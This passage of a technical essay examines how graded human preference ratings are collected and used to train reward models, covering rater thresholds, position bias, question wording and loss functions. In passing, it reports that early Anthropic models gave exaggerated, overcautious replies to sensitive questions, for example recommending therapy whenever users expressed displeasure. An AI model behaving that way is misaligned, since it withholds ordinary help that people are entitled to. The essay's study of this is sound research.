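Ruth and Omar choose the same side every time but give the same answer on only two of the six pairs. If a developer keeps only which side each rater chose, their different thresholds make no difference. If the developer first drops every "slightly better", as Anthropic dropped its weakest grade, Ruth contributes five pairs and Omar only three.

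A worse problem arises when they judge different pairs. Suppose Ruth judges only pair 4 and Omar only pair 5. The dataset then contains a "much better" for a difference of 1.7 and a "better" for a difference of 2.4. A reward model trained on the literal grades will wrongly learn that pair 4 has the larger difference.

Thresholds also affect how consistent a rater appears at each grade. Suppose Ruth and Omar are as noisy as the simulated raters in the previous section and judge the same kind of dataset twice.

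| First answer | Ruth chooses the same side again | Omar chooses the same side again |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 54% | 61% |
| "Better" or "much better" | 71% | 81% |
| Any grade | 67% | 67% |

Omar looks more consistent than Ruth at both levels, although the two are equally consistent overall. He says "slightly better" 71% of the time, including for many differences large enough to outweigh the noise. Ruth says it only 28% of the time, for the closest pairs. Repeat rates by grade therefore partly measure where people put their thresholds. In a study with ten participants, the strong preferences could also come mainly from a few people who often choose strong grades, which is another reason to be cautious about the 15-point gap.

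### Defined grades and calibration examples

The most obvious remedy is to tell raters what each grade means. Nvidia's guidelines describe the grades in words and also link them to the helpfulness scores, from 1 to 5, that raters give each response. "Slightly better" allows a difference of at most 1 point, "better" a difference of 1 or 2, and "much better" a difference of 2 or more.

These ranges overlap. A difference of 1 point allows "slightly better" or "better", and a difference of 2 allows "better" or "much better", so two raters who give identical marks can still choose different grades. The marks have the same problem as the grades, since a rater who avoids 1 and 5 will produce smaller differences than one who uses the whole range. Nvidia also defines each mark in words, which may help, but some of the variation between raters probably moves from the grades to the marks.

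In its guidelines, Nvidia also tells raters to consider the overall impact of mistakes instead of counting them. In its example, the question is who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, and the other gets those right but names England. Raters should prefer the first response despite its two mistakes. Without this rule, one rater might count errors and another might weigh them, and they could disagree about which response is better, as well as by how much.

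Both vendors worked from Nvidia's guidelines. If their raters did have different thresholds, then the written definitions weren't enough to prevent it.

Calibration examples are more concrete. Before starting, each rater grades some pairs and then sees the grades the developer considers right. If Ruth calls pair 2 "better" and learns the expected answer is "slightly better", she may raise her threshold for "better". Wang and colleagues describe a training course and trial assignments that raters had to pass before working on HelpSteer, Nvidia's first dataset in the series. They credit such measures with reducing poor annotations but don't report whether raters used the scale more uniformly afterwards.

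Calibration can also create differences between vendors. If each vendor writes its own examples, its raters may come to agree more with each other and less with the other vendor's raters, which could be what happened with Scale AI and Translated. A developer can reduce this risk by giving all vendors the same examples, then slipping some shared pairs into the real work to see whether differences remain. Touvron and colleagues observed a related effect in the example responses that Meta hired people to write for Llama 2, where data from different platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance.

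### Estimating each rater's thresholds

A developer can also leave the raters alone and correct for their thresholds afterwards. In the threshold picture, the probability that a rater's answer falls above a given threshold t is

P(answer above t) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − d))

where d is the true difference in favour of A. The developer fits one set of scores for the responses and a separate set of thresholds for each rater. With a true difference of 1.7, Ruth would say "A much better" 55% of the time, because her threshold for it is 1.5, and Omar only 21%, because his is 3. Once the developer knows both thresholds, the two answers no longer seem to conflict.

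This method needs many answers from each rater. Nvidia's 2025 dataset has more than 40,000 pairs, each rated by three to five people, but over 6,400 raters shared the work. On average, each gave only about 20 to 30 answers on the released pairs, and the developer would have to estimate five thresholds per rater from those. A common solution is to pull each rater's estimates towards the group average, strongly for raters with few answers and weakly for raters with many. Estimating separate thresholds for each rater would suit a project like Anthropic's better, since about 20 workers had produced most of its data at one point.

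The developer also has to know that the raters judged comparable pairs. If Omar got mostly pairs of similar quality, he would rarely say "much better" even if he used the same thresholds as Ruth. Assigning pairs at random solves this problem, as does having several raters judge each pair. Training a reward model with a single set of thresholds for everyone doesn't solve it, because the model would give Ruth and Omar the same thresholds, somewhere between hers and his.

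### Comparing strength only within a group

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that avoids estimating thresholds. The method divides the comparisons into groups, such as all those by one rater, and uses only the order of strength within each group. Ruth's "much better" counts as stronger than her "slightly better", but the method never compares it with Omar's grades. This works for any pair of thresholds, as long as each rater gives stronger grades to larger differences.

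The method then ranks the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest and puts a fixed item with a strength of 0 at the bottom. The reward model's predicted strength for a comparison is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. Training makes the correct ranking more probable, using a formula that picks the items one at a time. Suppose a group contains a strong preference with predicted strength s₁ and a slight preference with predicted strength s₂. The probability of the correct ranking is

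e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The first fraction is the probability of picking the strong preference first, and the second is the probability of picking the slight preference ahead of the fixed item. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the overall probability is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the model reverses the strengths, with s₁ at 1 and s₂ at 2, the loss is 1.53. The plain Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.44 in both cases, because the model still scores the right responses higher.

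If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so a developer can combine graded comparisons with ones that don't record strength.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested *ResponseRank* on simulated choices, using response time as the signal of preference strength because people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. They made some simulated groups faster than others, as real raters differ in speed. *ResponseRank* matched a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full dataset while using only 61% to 83% of the data. With all the comparisons in one group, it performed only slightly better than Bradley-Terry. Grouping helped here, but the researchers had built the differences between groups into the simulation.

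They then used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons from 227 crowdworkers. It has four judgements on each pair and grades preferences as "slight" or "clear". They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model can recognise the better response.

| Signal of strength | Groups | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | None | 3.0 points above Bradley-Terry |
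| Stated grade, slight or clear | By rater | 0.6 points above Bradley-Terry, not significant (p = 0.414) |
| Response time | By rater | Poor |

The result for stated grades is the most relevant to Ruth and Omar, and it is disappointing. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that stated grades are noisy, and that the method can only rank comparisons with different grades. If a rater calls nearly everything "clear", few of her comparisons can be ranked against each other. A scale with three or four strength grades might provide more usable rankings, but the researchers didn't test one. Their main comparison also doesn't include a version that pools stated grades across raters, so it doesn't show whether grouping by rater helped.

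Response time may have done poorly because MultiPref's raters also graded their preferences, judged separate qualities and wrote justifications. The recorded time would then include much more than the choice itself.

Some of the method's benefit may not come from preference strength. On new MultiPref pairs, a version trained on random rankings beat the main Bradley-Terry model, apparently because the ranking loss reduced overfitting. This advantage didn't carry over to RewardBench 2, where the model needed an informative signal.

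Agreement between raters was the most useful signal. With it, the method matched Bradley-Terry's RewardBench 2 score using about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four judgements, whereas a single rater can state a grade in moments. Agreement is also different from strength of preference. Four people may all slightly prefer the same response, or two may strongly prefer one response while the other two strongly prefer the other.

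## The direction of the scale and of the question

After choosing the grades, a developer still has to decide which response comes first on the form, what order the answers run in, and whether raters indicate which response they prefer and how strongly in one step or two. The developer also has to decide whether to ask for the better response or the worse one. These choices don't change the number of ordered outcomes, but any of them could change which response a rater names.

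### A lean towards the second response

In Nvidia's 2024 data, raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Much of the gap came from slight preferences, which favoured Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%. With more than 9,000 tasks, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. Raters may be more impressed by the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the responses in second place. Raters also gave Response 2 the higher helpfulness mark more often, in 39.3% of tasks against 33.9% for Response 1. The same people gave the marks and the preferences, presumably with the responses in the same order, so position could have influenced both, and the marks are not independent evidence that stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

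Slight preferences account for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point gap, and the two stronger grades account for only 1.4. If stronger models had written more of the second responses, the threshold picture would predict about 4 of the 5 points in the stronger grades, assuming normally distributed differences. The pattern fits better with raters who favour the second response when they can't otherwise decide. However, Nvidia's rule of favouring the shorter response in near-ties would produce a similar pattern if the second responses tended to be shorter.

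Randomizing the order of the responses would rule out the explanation about stronger models, because each model's responses would come second about half the time. Any large lean that remained would have to come from the raters or the form. Without random order, an uneven split is weak evidence of position bias. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, people chose between two persuaders, and the right answer came second in most of the cases they saw, so even someone with no position bias would have picked the second persuader more often.

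An even split can be misleading too. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, with randomised positions, people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. Three language models judging the same responses all chose the second more often, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it over 60% of the time. The human figure is good evidence against position bias only if people saw the responses in the randomised order, because shuffling the responses after people had judged them would produce an even split however biased they were.

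Opposite leans can also cancel out in an average. In Nvidia's 2025 dataset, which uses a scale from −3 to 3, the average preference was −0.128 for code, in favour of Response 1, and between 0.023 and 0.042 for the other three groups of prompts, in favour of Response 2. The overall average was −0.003, and Wang and colleagues took the low averages as a sign of low position bias. The lean on code is small, but twice the size of the 2024 lean (0.065) and too large to be chance in 8,857 pairs. The same vendor supplied the raters for code and for general questions, so a simple habit of favouring the last response can't explain both leans.

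### Showing each pair in both orders

A developer can separate position from quality by showing A first to half the raters and B first to the other half. Write d for the difference in score in favour of A, as before, and b for the advantage of being second. Then

P(choose A when A is second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + b)))

P(choose A when A is first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − b)))

| Situation | d | b | A chosen when first | A chosen when second |
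|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly better, no position bias | 0.2 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| Equal responses, bias towards second | 0 | 0.2 | 45% | 55% |
| A clearly better, bias towards second | 1 | 0.2 | 69% | 77% |
| B slightly better, bias towards second | −0.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 50% |

If the developer always shows A second, the top two rows both give 55%, and the developer can't tell whether A is the better response or is in the better position. In the bottom row, the responses would look equal although B is better. If the developer tests both orders, they can convert each percentage to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. The average of the two values is d, and half the difference between them is b. In the third row the log-odds are 0.8 and 1.2, so d is 1 and b is 0.2.

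Asking the same judge about both orders shows which choices change with the order, but some of these changes are only noise. A rater with no preference who flips a coin each time will pick the same position twice in half of all cases, but she will pick the first position both times just as often as the second. A gap between those two rates is therefore the sign of bias.

Researchers often run this check on language models that act as judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for such judges, the models chose the first response in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second response in both orders for 4.2%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that the share of first-place choices varied widely between judges, from 11% to 92% across 27 runs. It also notes that a judge who always picks the first text will score 50% for every pair once both orders are included.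 Balancing the order stops position from favouring either response, but it can't show which response a judge prefers if the judge chose by position alone.

People may remember their earlier answers, so a reversed pair should appear again only after a delay. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had eight annotators rate the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5. Each annotator saw three pairs again with A and B reversed, after at least 12 other items. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point.

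The method would work for preferences, but the result is weak evidence about position bias in them. A similarity rating doesn't favour either response, so a rater who always prefers the second response could still give perfectly consistent similarity ratings. Qiu and colleagues also reversed every repeated pair, so the few ratings that changed could reflect either the new order or the raters' ordinary inconsistency.

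How much position bias harms training depends on how the developer ordered the responses. If the order was random, the bias only adds noise, because an ordinary reward model isn't given each response's position. If one model's responses were usually in the position the bias favours, the reward model will learn to favour that model's style.

A model that reads both responses together can learn a position bias directly. Wang and colleagues trained one such model on the 2024 data and added a copy of each comparison with the responses swapped and the label changed to match. The model scored 88.1% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, compared with 86.8% without the copies. The copies stop the model from learning that the second response tends to win, but they can't correct the human judgements. If a rater chose B only because it came second, B is still labelled the winner in the swapped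 copy.

### The order of the answers

Survey researchers have run many experiments that reverse the order of the answers, and people often lean towards whichever end comes first. In *The effects of the direction of rating scales on survey responses*, Yan and Keusch (2015) reversed an 11-point scale in a telephone survey. Countries that people rated highly got higher ratings when the scale started with a high number.

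The effect of scale direction can be small. Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025), in *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, analysed an experiment in which 3,007 members of a Dutch panel answered 15 questions about mindfulness and politics. On a range from 0 to 1, the average answer was 0.567 when the high end came first and 0.551 when the low end did, a difference of about a tenth of a step on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared on seven-point scales but not on five-point ones, although a repeat survey a month later found no clear effect of scale length. The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys was about the same in both directions (0.57 and 0.56), so the direction did not make the answers noticeably less reliable.

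*Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* (2019) cites several experiments that found no effect, but the effects that others found consistently favoured the end of the scale that people saw first.

On a comparison scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", the same tendency would favour A. If the effect were as large as in the Dutch survey, reversing Nvidia's scale would move the average preference by about 0.1, or 0.05 to either side of the middle. That is close to the size of the 2024 lean, but the effect may be in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues list the answers favouring Response 1 first, and if raters saw them in that order, the effect would have helped Response 1. The comparison with the survey is also loose, because survey respondents were describing themselves and their opinions, while raters have two texts to check.

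To measure this effect separately, a developer has to vary the order of the answers independently of the order of the responses. Half of the layouts would then put the answers favoring the left-hand response on the right, which makes it easy to click the wrong answer.

The numbers on a scale may matter more than its direction. In *Rating Scales: Numeric Values May Change the Meaning of Scale Labels*, people rated how successful they had been, from "not successful at all" to "extremely successful". When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5. When they ran from −5 to 5, 13% chose one of the equivalent values, −5 to 0. After the researchers converted both scales to the same range, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3. As a share of the scale, this difference is more than five times as large as the effect of direction in the Dutch survey.

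People may have taken a negative number to mean failure rather than just a lack of success. If Nvidia's raters saw the numeric codes and avoided the negative ones, which favour Response 1, they would have leaned towards Response 2, as the 2024 raters did. A developer can avoid the problem by showing raters only the words, not the numbers.

### One step or two

The 20 professional designers in *DesignPref* (2025) compared pairs of interface designs on a four-point scale without a tie, giving their preference and its strength in a single answer. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) used a similar scale with a key for each answer: 1 for A much better, 2 for A better, 3 for B better and 4 for B much better.

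With this layout, pressing a key next to the intended one changes the side only if the rater meant to press 2 or 3, so slips tend to reverse only mild preferences. In a two-step design, a slip on the first question can reverse a preference of any strength, but the rater may notice the mistake when she reads the next question, especially if it repeats her choice ("How much better is B?").

The order of the options also has different effects in the two designs. On a single scale from A to B, a tendency to pick the options listed first favours one of the responses. In a two-step design, the rater sees the same list of grades whichever response she has chosen. If that list starts with "significantly better", the tendency makes preferences for both responses look stronger without favouring either.

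The two designs might also lead people to think differently. A rater who has just chosen B may look for reasons to justify the choice, and so grade it too strongly. Or she may judge the strength more carefully because she has already decided which response is better. On a single line, she can pick one of the two slight answers in the middle without thinking much about which.

All of this is inference, because no published experiment seems to have given raters the same pairs and the same grades in both one step and two. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) comes fairly close. It assigned people to one of six interfaces, including a slider with opposite ends and a pair of radio buttons. But the buttons recorded only which option a person preferred, so nobody chose an option and then graded the choice. A direct test could use Llama 2's labels,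 with half the raters answering Meta's two questions and the other half choosing from all eight answers at once.

### Asking for the worse response

Anthropic's red-teaming workers picked the more harmful response, so a developer has to reverse their labels before training a reward model to give good responses high scores.

| Question | Worker picks | Preferred response in training | Rejected response in training |
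|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | A | A | B |
| Which is more harmful? | A | B | A |

With graded answers, reversing the label means changing its sign. Developers who also vary the order of the responses have a second sign change to track and can easily miss one. Suppose the form records −3 when a worker strongly picks the response shown first, and the developer wants positive numbers to mean that A is better. A worker sees A first and calls it much more harmful. The developer has to change the sign once because A came first, which gives 3, and again because the question asked which response was worse, which gives −3. Forgetting one of these changes wrongly records A as much better. Forgetting both still gives −3, so a spot check of a few comparisons could miss the error.

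Forgetting to reverse the labels in a whole batch would train the reward model to score harmful responses higher, but scattered errors do less damage. If 5% of labels have the wrong sign at random, a true score difference of 1 shrinks to 0.89 and a difference of 3 shrinks to 2.28, but the responses stay in the same order.

A batch with reversed signs should be easy to find if raters also score each response. In Nvidia's 2024 data, the correlation between preferences and differences in helpfulness was 0.90, and reversed signs would have made it −0.90. Without such scores, a developer could test an existing reward model on the batch and look for accuracy well below 50%. But accuracy can also be that low when the signs are correct. Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality, because the two often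 conflict.

### How the question steered the conversation

Because Anthropic's workers continued each conversation from the response they picked, helpfulness conversations tended to improve and red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. Suppose each response has a 30% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. A worker who always picks the more harmful of two responses will continue from a harmful one 51% of the time, and a worker who always picks the less harmful one will do so 9% of the time. After four comparisons, the chance that the conversation contains no harmful response is 6% for the first worker and 69% for the second.

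Anthropic chose this design so that workers could fully trick and exploit the models, which was useful for its other research on harmful behaviour. Bai and colleagues came to think that the design made it harder to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed displeasure.

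A model can do well on harmlessness by flatly refusing, which is easy to learn. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful, and perhaps even talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". But the model could learn little from the data about what a good reply looks like after the first turn, because workers had kept choosing the worse response. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues recommend that others training harmless models have workers mainly choose the response that moves the conversation in a better direction.

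A developer could ask workers which response is more harmful and still continue the conversation from the less harmful one. This would keep the conversation closer to the behaviour the developer wants to teach, but make it harder for workers to explore how badly the model can behave.

### Whether the two questions mirror each other

Reversing the labels assumes that if 70% of workers would pick A as the more harmful response, 30% would pick it as the less harmful one. This follows if every worker applies the same standard to both questions, but the wording may draw their attention to different things. Suppose A gives dangerous instructions followed by a sincere warning, and B vaguely encourages the same plan. Workers asked for the more harmful response may focus on A's instructions, while those asked for the less harmful one may focus on its warning, so a majority could pick A on both questions.

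Workers may also choose a different strength of grade when the question is reversed. If two responses are both offensive, a worker might readily call one "much more harmful" but hesitate to call the other "much less harmful", because that sounds like praise. A reward model with symmetric thresholds would treat the two answers as equivalent.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the questions aren't interchangeable in practice. In early versions of the experiment, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour and also pick the least harmful response. Some found this confusing, and Bai and colleagues say it often led to errors in the data. But the confusion arose because picking the least harmful response conflicted with the workers' goal, so raters who judge finished conversations might not have this problem.

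A fair test would put each question to a different group of raters, using the same pairs, and would show every pair in both orders. If each pair appeared in only one order, position bias could make mirrored judgements look inconsistent. Suppose response A is less harmful by 1 point, is always shown second, and gains 0.2 from its position whichever question the raters answer. Raters would then pick A as less harmful 77% of the time and as more harmful 31% of the time. These add up to 108% instead of 100%, even though the raters apply the same standard to both questions.

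## Using the strength of preference to train a reward model

If a developer collects graded comparisons and then binarises them, the training data is the same as two buttons would have produced. The four main ways to keep the grade are to require a larger score difference for stronger preferences, give stronger preferences more weight, convert each grade into a probability, and have the reward model learn the thresholds between grades.

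The methods are easiest to compare on one example. A rater has given A the top grade on her scale, and the reward model scores A one point above B, so d is 1. Write σ for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The ordinary loss is

−log σ(d)

which is 0.31 whatever the grade.

### Margins and weights

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin m from the score difference:

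−log σ(d − m)

In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest grade. With m at 3, the loss in the example rises to 2.13, as if the model had scored A two points below B. The model has to score A four points above B to bring the loss back to 0.31.

In the threshold picture, σ(d − m) is the probability that a rater feels a difference greater than m. The margin acts as a threshold, and training makes it more likely that a rater would give at least the observed grade. This assumes that all raters have their thresholds at 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. It also ignores the upper limit of each grade. If "slightly better" covers differences from 1 to 2, a score difference of d = 6 should count as a mistake, but the margin loss keeps falling as d grows.

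Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by the grade, with m equal to 1, 2 or 3:

−m log σ(d)

The loss in the example is 0.94, the same as if the comparison appeared three times in the dataset. A weight matters mainly when comparisons conflict, because it doesn't set a target for the score difference. Suppose seven raters say that A is slightly better and three say that B is much better. Training on binarised data would put A ahead by 0.85 points. With weights, the seven slight preferences count for 7 and the three strong ones for 9, which puts B ahead by 0.25.

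That reversal is reasonable if "much better" reflects a difference three times as large, or a judgement three times as reliable, but a mistake if the three raters just use strong words more readily. Few datasets keep ten separate ratings of one pair, but similar conflicts arise across pairs, for example when some raters like long responses and others like short ones.

Wang and colleagues object that the margin produces a high loss even when the model has ranked the responses correctly, as in the example, and say this could push the model away from correct predictions. The margin can't do this directly on the pair itself, because the loss always falls as A's lead increases. It could do so indirectly, because a change that widens the gap in one pair may make the model rank other pairs wrongly. The weighted loss puts more emphasis on serious mistakes than the margin loss does. If the model scores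 A three points below B when the rater called A much better, the weighted loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00.

### Soft labels and thresholds

Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, treat the grade as a probability p that A is better. This is a soft label, in contrast to a label that says A definitely won:

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p for four grades. With p at 0.95, the loss in the example is 0.36. For each grade, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals p, which happens at a score difference of 2.94 for the top grade and 0.62 for the bottom one. The loss rises again if the difference grows further.

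Using soft labels means assuming that a grade measures how many people would agree with the rater. Stronger preferences are often more widely shared, but people can also agree on a weak one. If the responses differ only by a typo in B, nearly everyone will prefer A but call the difference negligible. The soft label for that pair is 0.65, although the true share preferring A is close to 1.

The fourth method uses the whole threshold picture. If a grade covers felt differences between a lower threshold t₁ and an upper threshold t₂, its probability is

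P(grade) = σ(d − t₁) − σ(d − t₂)

and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. This is the ordered logit formula. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its probability is just σ(d − t₁). With t₁ at 3, the loss in the example is 2.13, exactly as with Llama 2's margin. The two methods differ on the weaker grades, where the ordered logit also has an upper limit.

The table gives the losses for score differences of 1 and 4. In the ordered logit row, the thresholds are 1, 2 and 3 points, so "slightly better" covers differences from 1 to 2.

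| Method | Top grade, d = 1 | Top grade, d = 4 | "Slightly better", d = 1 | "Slightly better", d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Margin of 3 or 1 | 2.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Weight of 3 or 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Soft label of 0.95 or 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| Ordered logit | 2.13 | 0.31 | 1.47 | 2.63 |

The direction in which a loss changes matters when comparing methods, but its size means little. For a slight preference, only soft labels and the ordered logit have a higher loss when the better response leads by 4 than when it leads by 1. Under the other three methods, a reward model can keep increasing the slightly better response's lead without penalty.

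Afsharrad and colleagues have the reward model learn the thresholds together with the scores, so nobody has to guess how many points "much better" is worth. In the symmetric version, the thresholds are the same in both directions, so if raters need a difference of 2 to call A much better, they need the same difference to call B much better. The asymmetric version learns every threshold separately. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the responses reverses raters' answers.

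Asymmetric thresholds could help when raters have a position bias. Favouring the second response has the same effect as shifting every threshold slightly in its favour, so the thresholds can account for the bias and keep it out of the scores. Unlike the ranking method of Kaufmann and colleagues, neither version allows for raters who use the grades differently.

When the thresholds are learned, they and the scores can grow without limit during training. If every training pair falls in the right interval, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss without changing any prediction, and training can repeat this indefinitely. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds.

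They also test a loss that treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the difference is larger, rather than assigning a probability to each grade. The total loss is the sum of the binary losses. A prediction several grades from the truth is on the wrong side of several thresholds, so it has a higher loss than a near miss.

### What margins and weights achieved

Meta found only a small benefit from margins in its own 2023 tests. In an appendix, Touvron and colleagues compared helpfulness reward models trained with no margin, a small margin and a large margin.

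| Margins, from strongest to weakest grade | Accuracy on "significantly better" | Accuracy on "negligibly better/ unsure" | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margin was slightly better than the small one on clear pairs and slightly worse on close ones, as might be expected from a method that widens the score gap on clear pairs. Touvron and colleagues also found that margins pushed the scores towards two extremes, and warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change.

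In 2024 Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew. One possible reason is that binary data already reflect strength of preference. Raters choose more consistently when one response is much better, so with enough comparisons a Bradley-Terry model learns a larger score difference for those pairs even without a margin.

Nvidia's test, also from 2024, gave more favourable results for weighting by strength of preference. Wang and colleagues trained each reward model on the same comparisons, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested it on RewardBench. They then repeated the test, starting from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness scores.

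| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness model scored 93.0 before training on any comparisons, and only the weighted loss improved on that score. Training from scratch with the binary and margin losses gave the same overall score, but the margin model was 4.1 points better on safety and 3.1 points worse on reasoning.

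The advantage of about one point for weights in both columns is encouraging, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure such a small difference. For each method, the team tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four saved versions of the model, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Selecting models on the test itself makes all the scores somewhat too high and can change the order of methods with similar scores. When the team retrained the model that scored 93.7 without 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench, less than half a percent of the data, the score fell to 93.3, so differences of a few tenths may be noise.

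A related test suggests that asking raters for a grade was worthwhile. The Nvidia team made a second set of comparisons from the helpfulness marks, using the difference between two marks as the strength of preference. Training on this set with the same weighted loss and starting model produced a score of 92.9, slightly below the starting model's 93.0. The model had already learned from the marks, so they gave it no new information, whereas the graded comparisons did.

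The benefit didn't clearly carry over to a finished chat model. Wang and colleagues built the three losses into DPO and tested the resulting models on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a version of GPT-4 judges the answers. The binary, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of nearly three points. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, they scored 8.66, 8.58 and 8.74 out of 10. Nvidia still kept the weights for its 2025 dataset.

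### Do learned thresholds work better?

Afsharrad and colleagues (2026) report that their symmetric model beats the older methods by 2 to 5% on average. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of Nvidia's two datasets, which gives six settings. They tested the trained models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which measures whether reward models detect subtle errors and avoid favoring attractive style. The averages below come from their results for the individual settings.

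| Method | RewardBench, mean of six settings | Settings with the best score | RM-Bench, mean of six settings | Settings with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 0 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Weighted | 76.8 | 2 | 62.0 | 0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 1 | 59.9 | 0 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 78.5 | 3 | 63.8 | 4 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 75.1 | 0 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Separate question at each threshold | 75.3 | 0 | 60.7 | 1 |

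The claim is roughly right for RewardBench, where the symmetric model beats the weighted model by 1.8 points and soft labels by 4.7. It beats the margin method by only 1 point on RM-Bench. It has the best RewardBench average in three of the six settings, so a developer who switched to it could easily see no improvement.

Each result also comes from a single training run, and some of the differences look too large for the methods to explain. In one setting, the symmetric model scores 76.4 on RewardBench and the asymmetric one 68.5. They differ only in that the symmetric model learns three thresholds and the asymmetric one six, alongside 7 billion other parameters. Afsharrad and colleagues take the symmetric version's advantage as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. It could also mean that the asymmetric version is harder to train, or that results vary by several points between runs.

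The main results don't include a model trained on binarised data, so they compare ways of using grades without showing whether grades help at all. A separate analysis includes such a model for a single setting. On RewardBench, the binary model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the symmetric model 282. This large improvement is the best evidence in the study that the grades were useful, although it too rests on one run of each model.

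Afsharrad and colleagues put more emphasis on the size of those errors. When the binary model was wrong, it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average, compared with 0.5 for the symmetric model, a reduction of 87%. But the scores of a Bradley-Terry model have no natural unit. The penalty on the thresholds also keeps the symmetric model's scores small, including on pairs it ranks correctly. Dividing the binary model's scores by eight would produce a similar reduction without correcting any mistakes. A fairer comparison would divide each error by the model's typical score difference.

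### Predicting the grade itself

A model with thresholds can predict which grade a rater would give, as well as which response she would prefer. Afsharrad and colleagues say in their introduction that about 85% of its predictions on held-out data are within one grade of the correct one, a figure that comes from Nvidia's 2025 dataset. On the test set of the 2024 dataset, 72.5% of predictions are within one grade and 29.7% are exactly right.

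Afsharrad and colleagues use seven levels, from −3 to 3. In the 2024 data, 22% of pairs averaged to 0 and another 33% were slight preferences, so a program that always answered 0 without reading the responses would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time. The trained model clearly does better than this baseline, but by less than the 72.5% figure might suggest.

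The older methods did worse than this program. To compare them, Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the scores of finished reward models. The best of these predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time and came within one grade 48.7% of the time. They conclude that a model has to learn its thresholds during training. However, they fitted the thresholds on the same pairs that the reward models had trained on, where the score differences are likely to be larger than on new pairs. Thresholds that suit the training pairs would then be too far apart for the test pairs. Fitting them on a few hundred unseen pairs would take little work and might remove much of the gap.

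The study uses 9,125 pairs from the 2024 dataset, about 2,000 more than Nvidia kept for training. The difference matches the number of zeros that Nvidia dropped. Afsharrad and colleagues treat a 0 as "approximately equal", although it comes from Nvidia's averaging and not from a rater. The thresholds on either side of 0 are therefore weak evidence of when a rater feels that two responses are equal.

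### Moving every grade by one step

If exact grades mattered, training on slightly wrong ones should make the reward model noticeably worse. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by moving a share of the labels one level up or down at random, so a 2 became a 1 or a 3. In a second test, they replaced labels with a random level from −3 to 3. The table gives the RewardBench averages for the symmetric model in one setting.

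| Share of labels changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
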